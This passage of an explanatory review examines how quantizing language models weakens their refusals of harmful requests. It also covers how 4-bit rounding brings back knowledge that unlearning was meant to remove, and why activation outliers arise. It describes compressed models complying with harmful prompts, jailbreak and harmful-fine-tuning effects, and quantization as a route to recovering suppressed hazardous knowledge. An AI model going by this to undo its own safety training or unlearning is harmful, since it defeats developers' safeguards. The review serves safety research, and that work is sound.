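Banterhearts estimates that tests of this size can reliably detect only changes of about 18 points or more. Five of the nine hidden dangers are larger than that by either count: the AWQ and GPTQ versions of both Llama models, and the GPTQ version of phi-2. The argument depends mostly on these five, and three doubts remain about them.

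Rounding a model's weights should not make its answers much better, yet the smallest Llama model gained 8 points on BERTScore. Banterhearts attributes this to the compressed model complying with harmful requests at length instead of giving short refusals, which score badly as text. But the quality prompts asked for summaries, code and similar tasks, so there were few refusals for longer answers to replace. A change in the length or format of ordinary answers seems a more likely cause, because BERTScore is higher for answers that look more like the reference. That would mean something other than precision had changed.

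The software may have caused the lower refusal rates. The baselines ran in Ollama, while the AWQ and GPTQ versions ran in Transformers. Such programs can format a prompt differently or add their own instructions, and small models are sensitive to both. Comparing the compressed and uncompressed weights in the same program would separate the effect of quantization from that of the software.

A drop in refusals can also come from the choice of source weights. Developers often publish a base model, which only continues text, alongside a chat model trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. If someone compressed the base model and compared it with the chat model, refusals would fall sharply, but not because of rounding. Kadadekar calls the smallest model "llama3.2-1b", a name that doesn't show whether the AWQ and GPTQ versions were made from the base model or the chat model.

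The smaller Qwen model is better documented. Banterhearts' *Deployment safety notice* says that its GPTQ version was made from the chat model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. It also reports that refusals fell from 99% to 47% in a later comparison with a matched 16-bit baseline, which suggests that compression can do serious damage even when it starts from the right model. However, that version also lost 13 points of BERTScore in the main study, so a quality check would have caught the problem.

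Banterhearts lists Phi-2 as trained on human feedback, but Microsoft released it as a base model without that training. The baseline version refused 70% of harmful prompts according to the AI judge, compared with 91% to 100% for the other five models. If the measurements are right, Phi-2's later drop in refusals is a real change in behaviour, but weak evidence about what happens to safety training.

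Kadadekar also worked alone, tested only fairly small models and had no human check the labels. The study still shows that a version of a model can pass a quality check while refusing far less than the baseline, whatever the cause, so developers need to test refusals on the exact version they release.

### What other studies found

Chen and colleagues also found large safety losses alongside small quality losses. They compressed Llama-2-7B-Chat and a Gemma model with four methods, three of which train the model a little further on a set of example conversations. With ten harmless examples in the set, 4-bit versions of the Llama model complied with 17% to 42% of harmful requests, depending on the method, compared with 0.3% for the original. When the ten examples were harmful, compliance reached 85%.

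Rounding probably caused little of this. With one of the methods, LLM-QAT, the compliance rate was 16.9% at 4 bits and 15.1% at 8 bits. Rounding errors are so much smaller at 8 bits that any damage from them should nearly disappear. The extra training is a more likely cause, since even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals.

The fourth method, AWQ, involves no extra training. Chen and colleagues tested it under an attack that makes the model choose its words more randomly. The attack drew harmful answers from the original Llama model 29.8% of the time, and this rose to 42.4% when AWQ quantized the model to 4 bits and 39.1% at 8 bits. These figures should be compared with 29.8%, because the original model's score of 0.3% was measured under normal settings. It is unclear why quantizing to 8 bits raised the rate almost as much as quantizing to 4.

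Earlier results were more mixed, according to the review in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*. In *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), Hong and colleagues found that quantization was generally safer than pruning and that 4-bit Llama 2 models were at least as fair as the originals. Kharinaev and colleagues (2025) found that quantization could damage safety training, that methods involving further training did more harm, and that larger models behaved more consistently across methods. This last finding fits Kadadekar's results, where models with fewer than 3 billion parameters had the largest drops.

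Kumar and colleagues (2024) even reported that moderate quantization could make a model more resistant to jailbreaks, while heavy quantization made it less resistant. Hasan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they pruned LLaMA-2 Chat. A result by Belkhiter and colleagues (2024) suggests caution about such gains. Quantized models resisted attacks designed on another model better than the originals did, but were more vulnerable to attacks aimed at them directly. An attack tuned to one set of weights may fail on slightly different ones even if the new model is no safer. Image attacks similarly failed against defensive distillation until someone adapted them.

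The critical-weight study tested three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Quantizing them with AWQ or GPTQ reduced safety only a little in English but more in other languages. The GPTQ version of Llama 3.1 gave safe answers to 15% of harmful requests in Arabic, down from 32%, and to 7% in Korean, down from 15%. Direct safety tests in English alone would have missed most of this decline.

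Quality can also fall while refusal barely changes, as happened with the same Llama version. Its accuracy on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety, fell from 76.5% to 34.7%. Yet its rate of harmful answers on Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that a model should decline, rose by only 0.6 points. Answering questions about safety correctly and declining dangerous requests are evidently different abilities.

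Safety scores can make a broken model look unsafe. After quantization with an 8-bit method called SmoothQuant, the Gemma model wrote only irrelevant or invalid text, but two of the safety tests recorded this as a 100% success rate for the attacker. The researchers noticed and left the model out of their later comparisons, but an average over many models could easily hide such an error.

### Keeping refusals through compression

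Some repairs begin before anyone compresses the model. Safety training may leave a model with weights that work well while slightly different weights work badly. Rounding then moves it to one of those worse settings, a problem that also affects unlearning, since removed knowledge can return after quantization. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, measure the weakness as

Rob(θ) = E[f(θ + ρv)] − f(θ)

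where θ is the model's weights, f is the loss on safety examples, v is random noise and ρ sets its size. E stands for the average over many random choices of v. The result is how much worse the model gets, on average, when someone disturbs its weights.

To reduce this gap, Liu and colleagues add a short stage after ordinary safety training. They nudge the weights in a random direction, then in the opposite one, and compare the losses. If the first nudge gives the lower loss, they move the weights a little that way. Because every comparison uses nudged weights, the method favours weights that still work when nudged. They prove that, once ordinary training has converged, one small enough step reduces the gap on average if the losses are sufficiently smooth.

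The proof covers random noise, but rounding errors are not random in the same way. So Liu and colleagues also measure how much quantizing each layer harms safety, and concentrate on the most sensitive layers. These layers differ from the ones that common pruning scores, including Wanda's, rate as important.

Other researchers change the compression itself. Ordinary methods try to reproduce each layer's output, without regard to whether an error affects grammar or refusals. The critical-weight study instead keeps some weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4. For safety, it ranks each weight by

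SafeScore(θ) = I_safe(θ) − β × I_gen(θ)

Here θ is a single weight. I_safe measures how sensitive the loss on a set of harmful requests is to that weight, I_gen measures the same sensitivity for ordinary instructions, and β sets how much I_gen counts. A weight scores highly if it matters more for safety than for general ability. The researchers add a similar score for fairness and protect the weights with the highest totals.

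In the main test, 60% of the weights were protected by keeping them at 16 bits, and the rest were quantized to 4 bits. The Llama model then gave safe answers to 90% of harmful requests in English, compared with 83% for the original and 81% for ordinary AWQ. But the weights then average 11.2 bits (0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4), so most of the memory saving is lost. Protecting 20% lowers the average to 6.4 bits. That version still gave fewer harmful answers than the original on Do-Not-Answer (4.8% against 6.1%), though its SafetyBench accuracy fell by 2.7 points.

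The gains in other languages are harder to explain. In Korean, the share of safe answers rose from 15% in the original model to 66% in the version with 60% protection. Protecting weights can explain why a model stays as safe as the original, but not why it becomes much safer. Rounding the unprotected weights must also have changed the model's behaviour, and the scoring method gives no reason to expect that change to improve safety.

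Chen and colleagues repair the model after compression. They use the original model to help build a set of training examples, then train the compressed model to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones. They change only the weights that matter most for safety, which is meant to preserve the quality of the model's other answers.

### Using quantization to restore refusals

*Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses quantization to repair safety damage caused by fine-tuning. Companies often fine-tune a chat model for a particular job, and a few harmful examples in the training data can undo much of its safety training. Since most companies quantize the model afterwards anyway, *Q-realign* adds a safety goal to that step.

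The method first records the original chat model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. In each layer, it fits a simple classifier to separate the two groups. Fine-tuning blurs this separation, so activations on harmful requests start to resemble those on harmless ones. The method aims to restore the separation while converting weights and activations to 8 bits.

The method adjusts how quantization rescales each layer and where it cuts off extreme weights. For each example, it tries to minimize

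(1 − y) × ‖Wh − Ŵĥ‖² + y × λ × log(1 + e^−(w·ĥ + b))

W and h are the layer's weights and input activations before quantization, and Ŵ and ĥ are their quantized versions. The classifier has weights w and an offset b, and λ sets the strength of the safety goal. y is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, so only one half of the formula applies to each example. For harmless requests, the method preserves the layer's output as ordinary quantization would. For harmful ones, it pushes the activations towards the harmful side of the classifier's boundary. If a harmful request has a classifier score w·ĥ + b of −2, which is on the harmless side, the penalty before multiplying by λ is about 2.13, compared with 0.13 for a score of +2.

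Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary instructions mixed with different shares of harmful examples. When 20% were harmful, the model's harmful score, which measures how often it answered dangerously, reached 51%. Q-realign reduced this to 11%, while the best competing repair reduced it to 20%. Averaged over all the mixtures, accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 47.9% to 47.2%. Q-realign took less than 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

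The second half of the formula restores the refusals, not the rounding itself. With only the first half, the method would copy the fine-tuned model, including its willingness to answer harmful requests. Quantization is a convenient time to apply the second half because engineers are already adjusting each layer. Lin and colleagues' defensive quantization also got most of its benefit from an added penalty.

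The experiment also used 8 bits, so its results may not apply to 4-bit models, where Kadadekar found the largest losses. Kadadekar's models could stop refusing even when they kept their refusal direction, so separating harmful from harmless activations doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. The fall in harmful answers is better evidence for Q-realign, but a developer would have to measure it again after compressing the model further.

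## Removed knowledge that returns after quantization

Quantization can also undo unlearning, the removal of certain knowledge from a trained model. A publisher may want its novels out of a model, a private person may invoke the EU's right to be forgotten, and a developer may not want a model to know about dangerous pathogens. The surest way to remove the knowledge is to retrain the model without the unwanted text, but that is far too expensive for a large model. Unlearning methods are meant to achieve nearly the same result with a short extra stage of training.

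In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether unlearning lasts when someone stores the unlearned model in 4 bits, as many people do to fit an open model on a smaller machine. In most of their tests, the model reproduced the "forgotten" text again.

### Why unlearning changes the weights so little

Most unlearning methods use two collections of text: a forget set, which the model should lose, and a retain set, which stands for what it should keep. Training minimizes

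L_forget + α × L_retain

L_forget is high when the model still performs well on the forget set, L_retain is high when it performs badly on the retain set, and α is the weight on L_retain.

Zhang and colleagues tested two methods for making a model forget text. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so each step makes the text to be forgotten (the forget set) less likely. It has no natural stopping point and can badly damage the model. Negative preference optimization (NPO) compares the text's current probability with its probability under the original model, and makes smaller updates once the text has become much less likely.

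The experiments tested each method alone and with two constraints that protect the model's other knowledge. The training constraint continues ordinary training on the retain set. The matching constraint penalizes differences between the new model's next-token probabilities on that set and the original model's.

Both constraints hold the weights close to where they started. Engineers also use a low learning rate, which limits how far each training step moves the weights. The unlearning benchmark MUSE uses 0.00001, while Meta trained Llama 3 8B at up to 0.0003. Engineers limit these changes because unlearning can also damage the model's performance on text it should retain. On MUSE, gradient ascent reduced that performance by 18% with a constraint and eliminated nearly all of it without one.

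### What came back at 4 bits

MUSE supplies two models, each with 7 billion parameters. One was trained on a set of BBC news articles and must forget some of them. The other was trained on the Harry Potter novels and pages from a fan wiki, and must forget the novels but keep the wiki. To measure copying, the benchmark gives the model the start of a forgotten passage and scores from 0 to 100 how much its continuation overlaps with the real one. It also scores the model's answers to questions about the forgotten and the retained text.

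The table shows the results of Zhang and colleagues for the news articles. The retrained model never saw the forgotten ones.

| Model | Copying, full precision | Copying, 4 bits | Retained knowledge, full precision | Retained knowledge, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 34.2 | 55.2 | 48.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 18.5 | 55.0 | 46.5 |
| Gradient ascent, training constraint | 0.0 | 25.0 | 34.2 | 47.7 |
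| Gradient ascent, matching constraint | 14.1 | 33.8 | 23.1 | 45.8 |
| NPO, training constraint | 0.3 | 33.2 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| NPO, matching constraint | 16.6 | 34.1 | 33.3 | 48.8 |

At 4 bits, three of the four unlearned models copied about as much as the 4-bit original. They also answered questions about the retained articles better than they had before quantization, which normally makes a model worse. Rounding seems to have undone the whole edit, including its damage to other knowledge.

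The scores barely changed at 8 bits. GPTQ and AWQ round more carefully but gave about the same results at 4 bits as plain rounding. Unconstrained gradient ascent still scored 0 for copying at 4 bits, but only because it had ruined the model, which also scored 0 on the retained articles.

Recovery was less complete on RWKU, a benchmark for removing knowledge about famous people from models. Gradient ascent had lowered the score on direct questions from 76.4 to 27.6, and 4-bit quantization brought it back to 49.3. With NPO, quantization raised the score only from 36.1 to 42.7.

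### One failure, several percentages

Zhang and colleagues found that unlearning methods with a constraint left, on average, 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization.

The second figure depends on the divisor. In the paper's leading example, gradient ascent with the matching constraint left 13% of the knowledge of the novels, which rose to 89% at 4 bits. The 89% is the unlearned model's copying score at 4 bits, 75.6, divided by the original model's 4-bit score, 85.3. Dividing by the original's full-precision score, 99.8, would give 76%. The average seems to use the original's 4-bit scores too. A simple average across copying and question answering on both datasets is 86% with those divisors and 62% with the full-precision ones.

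Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, gave lower figures for the news articles, about 13% at full precision and about 54% at 4 bits. These come from the 2024 scores, not from a new experiment. The four constrained methods in the table have an average copying score of 7.75 at full precision and 31.5 at 4 bits, which are about 13% and 54% of the original's 58.4.

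Neither calculation accounts for the score of the retrained model, which never saw the forgotten articles but still scores 20.8, presumably because news stories share many words and phrases. The 2026 calculation would give this model a retention of 36%, although it never learned the material. A fairer scale runs from the retrained model's score to the original's, both at 4 bits. On that scale, the unlearned models had gone 83% of the way back to the original for the news articles and 61% for the novels. The 83% matches the published average only by coincidence.

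Later papers do not always repeat the finding correctly. Mishra and Mehreen (2026) write in *QUAIL* that quantization can restore "up to 80% or more" of the forgotten knowledge. If they took this from the 2024 paper, they turned an average into a maximum, because the highest single result there is almost 100%, for NPO with the matching constraint on the news articles. They also confuse the knowledge a model has after quantization with the knowledge that came back. A rise from 21% of the original knowledge before quantization to 83% after it restores 62 of the 79 points that unlearning removed, or 78%.

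*DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) leaves out the percentage and calls the 2024 study "concurrent work" on models compressed with GPTQ. However, the 2024 study appeared a year and a half earlier, and its main test used plain rounding.

### How rounding erases an edit

Suppose a layer's weights run from −1 to 1. Zhang and colleagues approximate the quantization step as the range divided by 2^b, so at 4 bits it is 2/16, or 0.125. If unlearning raises a weight from 0.26 to 0.30, the two values are 2.08 and 2.4 steps from zero. Both round to 2 steps, or 0.25, so quantization erases the edit. At 8 bits the step is about 0.0078, so the weights round to 33 and 38 steps, or about 0.258 and 0.297, and remain different.

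Whether an edit vanishes also depends on where the weight started. Rounding switches from one stored value to the next at a boundary halfway between them. The nearest boundary above 0.26 is 0.3125, so an edit that ended at 0.32 would have survived. Boundaries lie one step apart. If an edit of size d starts at a random position and d is smaller than the step, the chance that it crosses a boundary is d/step. The chance that rounding erases it is therefore

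P(erased) = 1 − d / step

With a step of 0.125, rounding has a 0.68 chance (1 − 0.04/0.125) of erasing an edit of 0.04. An edit at least as large as the step always crosses a boundary, so the same edit is safe at 8 bits, where the step is smaller than 0.04. Even a tiny edit survives if the weight starts close enough to a boundary, although Zhang and colleagues write that an edit must exceed the step to have any effect, and Mishra and Mehreen set the limit at half a step.

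In practice, the edits are very small. Mishra and Mehreen compared the news model before and after gradient ascent with the training constraint. About 83% of the weights had not changed, and the average change was 0.00003, while the 4-bit quantization step was 0.27. After rounding, more than 99.9% of the weights had the same value as in the rounded original.

That percentage overstates the overlap that occurs in practice, because it was calculated with one step size for the whole model or for each weight matrix. Common 4-bit software sets a separate scale for each small block of weights, for example 64 at a time, so most of its steps are smaller.

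Their 8-bit result is harder to explain, because about 99% of the weights rounded to the same value there too, yet 8-bit models usually stay unlearned. The finer scales in real software may partly explain this. Another reason may be that rounding enlarges the edits it does not erase. In the example above, 32% of edits survive, and each grows from 0.04 to 0.125, so the average change is still 0.04. Rounding replaces many small, coordinated changes with fewer large ones in haphazard places. Larger steps make the result more haphazard, and at 4 bits this may be enough to overwhelm the edit's effect.

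### Edits designed to survive

Because quantization can erase small edits, Zhang and colleagues made larger ones by raising the learning rate to 0.0001, ten times the usual value. To limit damage to the model, their method, SURE, changes only the modules (parts of a layer, such as an attention head) where the forget loss has the largest gradients.

For gradient ascent with the matching constraint, SURE cut the 4-bit model's score for copying the novels from 75.6 to 16.4, close to the retrained model's 13.6. It also lowered the score on the retained wiki pages from 51.3 to 35.5. SURE was much less effective at removing knowledge that the model could express in different words. With NPO and the matching constraint, the 4-bit model scored 36.9 on questions about the novels, compared with 36.8 for the 4-bit version of the original model before unlearning. Applying the high learning rate to every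 module reduced retained knowledge to almost nothing in three of four cases.

Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, also make larger edits, but restrict their form. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose scaled product is added to it:

W + (α / r) × BA

Here α is a scaling factor and r, the rank, is the number of columns in B and rows in A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a rank of 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This restriction makes a higher learning rate less destructive.

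LoRA gave mixed results. With gradient ascent and the matching constraint, the LoRA model scored 0 on questions about the novels at 4 bits, compared with 23.6 for ordinary unlearning, and it kept more of its other knowledge. But with NPO and the training constraint on the news articles, LoRA raised the 4-bit copying score from 23.9 to 37.8.

Mishra and Mehreen try to force larger weight changes by adding a penalty whenever the new model's logits for a forgotten example are within a fixed margin of the original's. They argue that a large change in the logits requires large changes in the weights, but many tiny weight changes can also add up to a large change in the logits. The penalty did not help in their test. The 4-bit news model had a copying score of 24.4 without the penalty. Across ten settings with it, the score ranged from 24.2 to 37.0 and was higher than 24.4 in nine.

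Another approach is to round the weights during unlearning, so that the model has to forget in its rounded form as well. Khan and Sohel minimize

−L_f(θ) − α × L_f(Q(θ)) + λ × L_r(θ)

where θ is the model's weights, Q(θ) is their 4-bit version, and L_f and L_r are the ordinary losses on the forget and retain sets. The minus signs push the loss on the forget set up, both before and after rounding. They tested this on questions about invented authors. Accuracy on the forgotten authors stayed at about 0.04 at 4 bits, but accuracy on the retained authors fell from 0.52, the level with plain gradient ascent, to 0.045. The model had forgotten all of them about equally. With a smaller α, retained accuracy was 0.32, but at full precision the model still had an accuracy of 0.28 on the authors it was supposed to forget.

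Wang and colleagues apply the idea to far fewer weights. Like Liu and colleagues in the case of refusals, they argue that slightly different weights would undo what training achieved. To find the weights responsible, they calculate

ρ = F_f / (F_r + ε)

for each weight. F_f and F_r are its average squared gradients on the forget and retain sets, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A high ρ means that a small change in the weight affects the forgotten text much more than the retained text. During unlearning, they round the matrix rows that contain the highest-scoring weights, about 0.1% of the model's parameters, so that training settles where rounding does little harm. They also freeze the layers that matter least for forgetting.

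The next table compares this method with SURE on the news articles. All the models are at 4 bits, and the last three use gradient ascent with the matching constraint.

| Model | Copying | Forgotten knowledge | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.2 | 54.4 | 48.2 |
| Retrained | 18.5 | 36.0 | 46.5 |
| Ordinary unlearning | 33.8 | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| With SURE | 19.3 | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| With selective rounding | 22.2 | 33.0 | 38.9 |

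Selective rounding keeps more of the retained knowledge than SURE and forgets almost as well, but falls well short of the retrained model. With NPO and the matching constraint, its advantage over SURE in retained knowledge shrinks to about one point.

The optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, may also affect whether removed knowledge returns. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025) reports that simpler optimizers, which use cruder information about the gradient, can make unlearning more robust. Unlearning with Sophia, an optimizer that also uses the curvature of the loss, was less robust to quantization than unlearning with Adam, the standard choice.

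*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports 4-bit copying scores of 5.8 for the news articles and 0.9 for the novels, far below the 18.5 and 13.6 of models retrained without those texts. If a model's output overlaps with a text less than the output of a model that never read it, the first model has probably learned to avoid the text, which is different from not knowing it.

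### Whether the knowledge was ever gone

Plain rounding uses only the unlearned model's weights, so it cannot add a Harry Potter passage that those weights do not contain. Wherever the text came back after rounding, the full-precision model still contained it. The unlearning edits in those cases were shallow, meaning they suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

How often this happens is less clear. When Abitante and colleagues reran the standard unlearning methods with constraints, copying did not increase at 4 bits in any of the eight cases, although they present the results as evidence of the failure. Unlearning had removed too little from most of these models for much to come back. But gradient ascent with either constraint had cut copying of the novels from 99.7 to 0, and it stayed at 0 at 4 bits. In the 2024 test, copying had gone back up to 17.9 and 75.6 with the same two methods.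 The two teams tuned the constraints differently and report using different base models for the novels, so the failure may depend on such choices.

Khan and Sohel found that forgotten answers returned at 4 bits when they simulated rounding on models trained with LoRA. When they merged the LoRA changes into the weights and used real 4-bit software, the answers did not return. Their simulation is also questionable because at 8 bits it gave an accuracy of exactly 0 on the forgotten authors for every method, even those that had removed almost nothing at full precision. They call 8-bit rounding harmless, but the simulation more likely broke the model.

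Even if the knowledge does not return after quantization, it may still be in the model, because a larger edit can also hide knowledge without removing it, and hide it more securely than a small edit does. Developers who want to remove dangerous knowledge completely sometimes try to confine it to a part of the model that they can delete.

Further training is a harder test of ordinary unlearning than rounding is. In one of Khan and Sohel's models, simulated 4-bit rounding raised accuracy on the forgotten authors from 0.03 to 0.26, while 50 steps of fine-tuning raised it to 0.44. *RepSelect* (2026) tested methods for removing hazardous biology knowledge from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Quantization recovered almost nothing after removal with the paper's own method, but for every method tested, no attack recovered more knowledge than fine-tuning on material related to what the model had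 forgotten. Fine-tuning requires suitable text and some computing power, but quantization requires no training or forgotten text, so people may undo an edit unintentionally when they quantize a model.

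## Very large activations, from a quantization problem to a question about how models work

Rounding a model's weights to 8 bits usually does little harm, but rounding its activations can ruin the model because a few activations are enormous. Engineers first encountered these outliers as an obstacle to compression. Interpretability researchers then used them to test a basic assumption about transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Engineers have since used similar ideas to build models that are easier to compress.

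### How one value ruins the rounding

Engineers round activations as well as weights so that a chip can do its multiplications in 8-bit whole numbers, which takes less time and energy. A common method, absmax, divides every value by

step = max|x| / 127

and rounds the result to a whole number between −127 and 127. If the largest value is 60, the step is about 0.47. A value of 0.2 is then less than half a step and becomes 0, as does everything else within 0.24 of zero. If the largest value were 3, the step would be 0.024, and 0.2 would come back as 0.19. Cutting the range off at 3 doesn't solve the problem, because the 60 would then become a 3.

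### Outliers in BERT

*Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2021) reports this problem in BERT, an early language model from Google. Rounding BERT's weights and activations to 8 bits lowered its average score on a set of language tests from 83.1 to 71.0. Rounding only the weights gave a score of 83.2, so the drop came from rounding the activations.

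A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer reads the list and adds its results to it. BERT's list has 768 numbers, or coordinates. On one test, rounding all the activations cut BERT's accuracy from 84.9% to 42.7%, but leaving the residual stream unrounded at a single point in each layer brought it back to 82.6%. The unusually large values there were in the same few coordinates regardless of the text, and they tended to occur at a special token that marks the end of a sentence.

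This separator token has an odd role in BERT's attention layers, which move information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads. A head gives every token a score, uses softmax to turn the scores into weights, and outputs the weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors, which are lists of numbers. Because the weights must add up to 1, a head can't ignore every token, even when none are relevant to it. Clark and colleagues had argued in 2019 that when this happens, the head attends to the separator, which amounts to doing nothing. Bondarenko and colleagues linked the outliers to this pattern. Huge values in one layer raise the separator's score in the next, so most tokens attend to it.

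One remedy is to keep the outliers in 16 bits. Another is to divide the coordinates into groups and give each group its own quantization step, so an outlier reduces precision only within its group. Giving every coordinate its own step would be more exact, but the chip would have to rescale its running total repeatedly instead of once at the end.

### Outlier features in larger models

*LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reports the same problem in models with up to 13 billion parameters. In the paper, an outlier feature is a coordinate whose magnitude is at least 6 in at least 25% of the layers and at least 6% of the token positions. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 of these large values, all in six coordinates. Setting the outlier features to zero raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, while doing the same to randomly chosen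 coordinates raised it by about 0.1%.

The outliers seemed to spread suddenly as models grew. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers rose from 65% to 100%, and the share of token positions rose from 35% to 75%. The spread was smooth when Dettmers and colleagues ordered the same models by perplexity, so the apparent jump depends on measuring progress by parameter count. They also set the 25% and 6% thresholds so that their smallest model would have exactly one outlier feature, which makes small models appear to have fewer outliers than they would under a looser definition.

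Their fix, also called LLM.int8(), relies on the fact that a matrix product is a sum over coordinates:

XW ≈ (outlier coordinates, in 16 bits) + (all other coordinates, in 8 bits)

Models with up to 13 billion parameters had at most seven outlier features (dimensions with very large activations), so more than 99.9% of the values could stay in 8 bits.

| Method | 2.7 billion | 6.7 billion | 13 billion |
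|---|---|---|---|
| No rounding | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| 8-bit absmax | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
| LLM.int8() | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

With absmax quantization, the largest model here performed worse than the smallest. LLM.int8() removed the loss in performance without requiring an explanation of why the outliers exist.

### Why particular coordinates matter

Knowing where the outliers are is enough to compress a model. In the Anthropic study *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) asked why the outliers line up with particular coordinates. Almost nothing in a transformer's design gives a reason to expect this alignment.

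Each layer reads from the residual stream and writes to it by multiplying by a matrix. Rotating the stream and adjusting all the matrices to match changes the internal numbers but not the model's outputs. In two dimensions, a feature stored as (60, 0) becomes (42.4, 42.4) after a 45-degree rotation. If training picks directions arbitrarily, a large feature should be spread across all d coordinates, with about 1/√d of its size in each. The Anthropic model had 1,280 coordinates, so a feature of size 60 should add about 1.7 to a typical one. But a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with values above 6. Interpretability researchers say that such a stream has a privileged basis, meaning that its individual coordinates have special significance.

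A cut-off of 6 is arbitrary, so Elhage and colleagues also measured kurtosis, which shows how far a few extreme values dominate a list:

kurtosis = average of (x − μ)⁴ / (average of (x − μ)²)²

Here μ is the mean of a token's activations. Features in random directions should produce a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. A list of 1,280 numbers in which one is 60 and the rest are 1 or −1 has a kurtosis of about 700. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3, but fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers rotated the activations at random.

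They then looked for the cause. Layer normalization, which rescales a token's activations before they enter a layer, treats some coordinates slightly differently from others. The outliers remained when they used a version that treats all coordinates alike. They also considered the limited precision of computer arithmetic, but rotating a finished model barely changed its loss.

The most informative experiment trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. In one model, every layer used the same rotation, and the outliers disappeared from the stream but remained in the coordinates the layers compute in. In another, every read and write had its own rotation, and the outliers almost vanished everywhere. Both models learned as well as an ordinary one, so a transformer does not need a privileged basis to work well. The outliers appear to build up when many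 layers share coordinates.

That left the optimizer, Adam, as the main suspect. It changes each weight by

Δw = −η × m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of that weight's gradient, v is a running average of the squared gradient, and ε is a small constant. Dividing by √v makes the result depend on the choice of coordinates. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 4), Adam's first step changes both by about the same amount. If someone first rotates the coordinates so that the same gradient reads (5, 0), Adam changes only the first, and the step goes in a different direction. Plain gradient descent moves in proportion to the gradient, so it takes the same step in either case. Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only provisionally, because they had reached it by elimination and had not trained a model without it.

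### Changing the optimizer

Caples and Neuhaus ran the missing test in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They trained a 12-million-parameter model on children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent. Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent. They call this result conclusive, which is fair for a model of that size. Gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so repeating the test on a large model would take a lot of compute.

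He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, avoided that drawback with SOAP, an optimizer that applies Adam's rule in rotated coordinates and updates the rotation during training. In a 125-million-parameter model trained with Adam, 8-bit rounding raised perplexity from 15.4 to 59.0. With SOAP, it rose only from 14.8 to 16.4.

Normalization also matters. When He and colleagues kept Adam but replaced the usual normalization layers with other ways of keeping training stable, perplexity rose only from 15.0 to 15.6. They suggest that extreme outliers come from Adam-like optimizers and normalization acting together. This is compatible with the Anthropic result, because Elhage and colleagues changed the type of normalization but never removed it. The same experiments weaken the idea that outliers become a problem only in very large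 models, since the models tested had about a fiftieth as many parameters as those in which Dettmers and colleagues saw the jump.

Kurtosis is a useful but inexact predictor of how much quantization will harm a model. Raising Adam's ε lowered the standard model's kurtosis from 61 to 44 but increased its 8-bit perplexity from 59 to 216.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of a new optimizer in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. They chose Muon to eliminate "privileged bases", a term from interpretability research, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. The model's activations had an excess kurtosis of 0.04, compared with 1,819 in standard models. At 4 bits, it averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for a model trained with Adam. But they also changed the normalization and added a layer that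 spreads out the values entering the network, so *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) rightly warns against attributing all of the improvement to Muon.

Rotation also works on a model that has already been trained. In *QuaRot*, Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) rotate the residual stream to spread each outlier over many coordinates, and adjust the weights to keep the output the same. Quantizing the weights and activations to 4 bits then raised the perplexity of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model by at most 0.47. Elhage and colleagues had used the same symmetry to argue that the outliers should not exist.

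More recent evidence also points to Adam as a cause. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) examined weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights towards zero during training. The raw gradients were about a hundred times too weak to maintain the largest coordinates against this shrinkage, but Adam's division by √v amplified them enough. Three copies of one model, trained from different random starting points, shared none of their three largest coordinates, so which coordinates become outliers is largely a matter of chance.

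### Letting attention heads do nothing

Adam is a better explanation for why large activations line up with individual coordinates than for why they are so large. Measuring kurtosis can't settle why they are so large, because a huge activation spread evenly across all coordinates would not raise it.

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, attribute the size of these activations to attention heads that do almost nothing. In BERT, more than 97% of the outliers they recorded occurred at separators, full stops and commas. The heads gave nearly all their attention to these tokens, whose value vectors were close to zero, so the heads added almost nothing to the residual stream.

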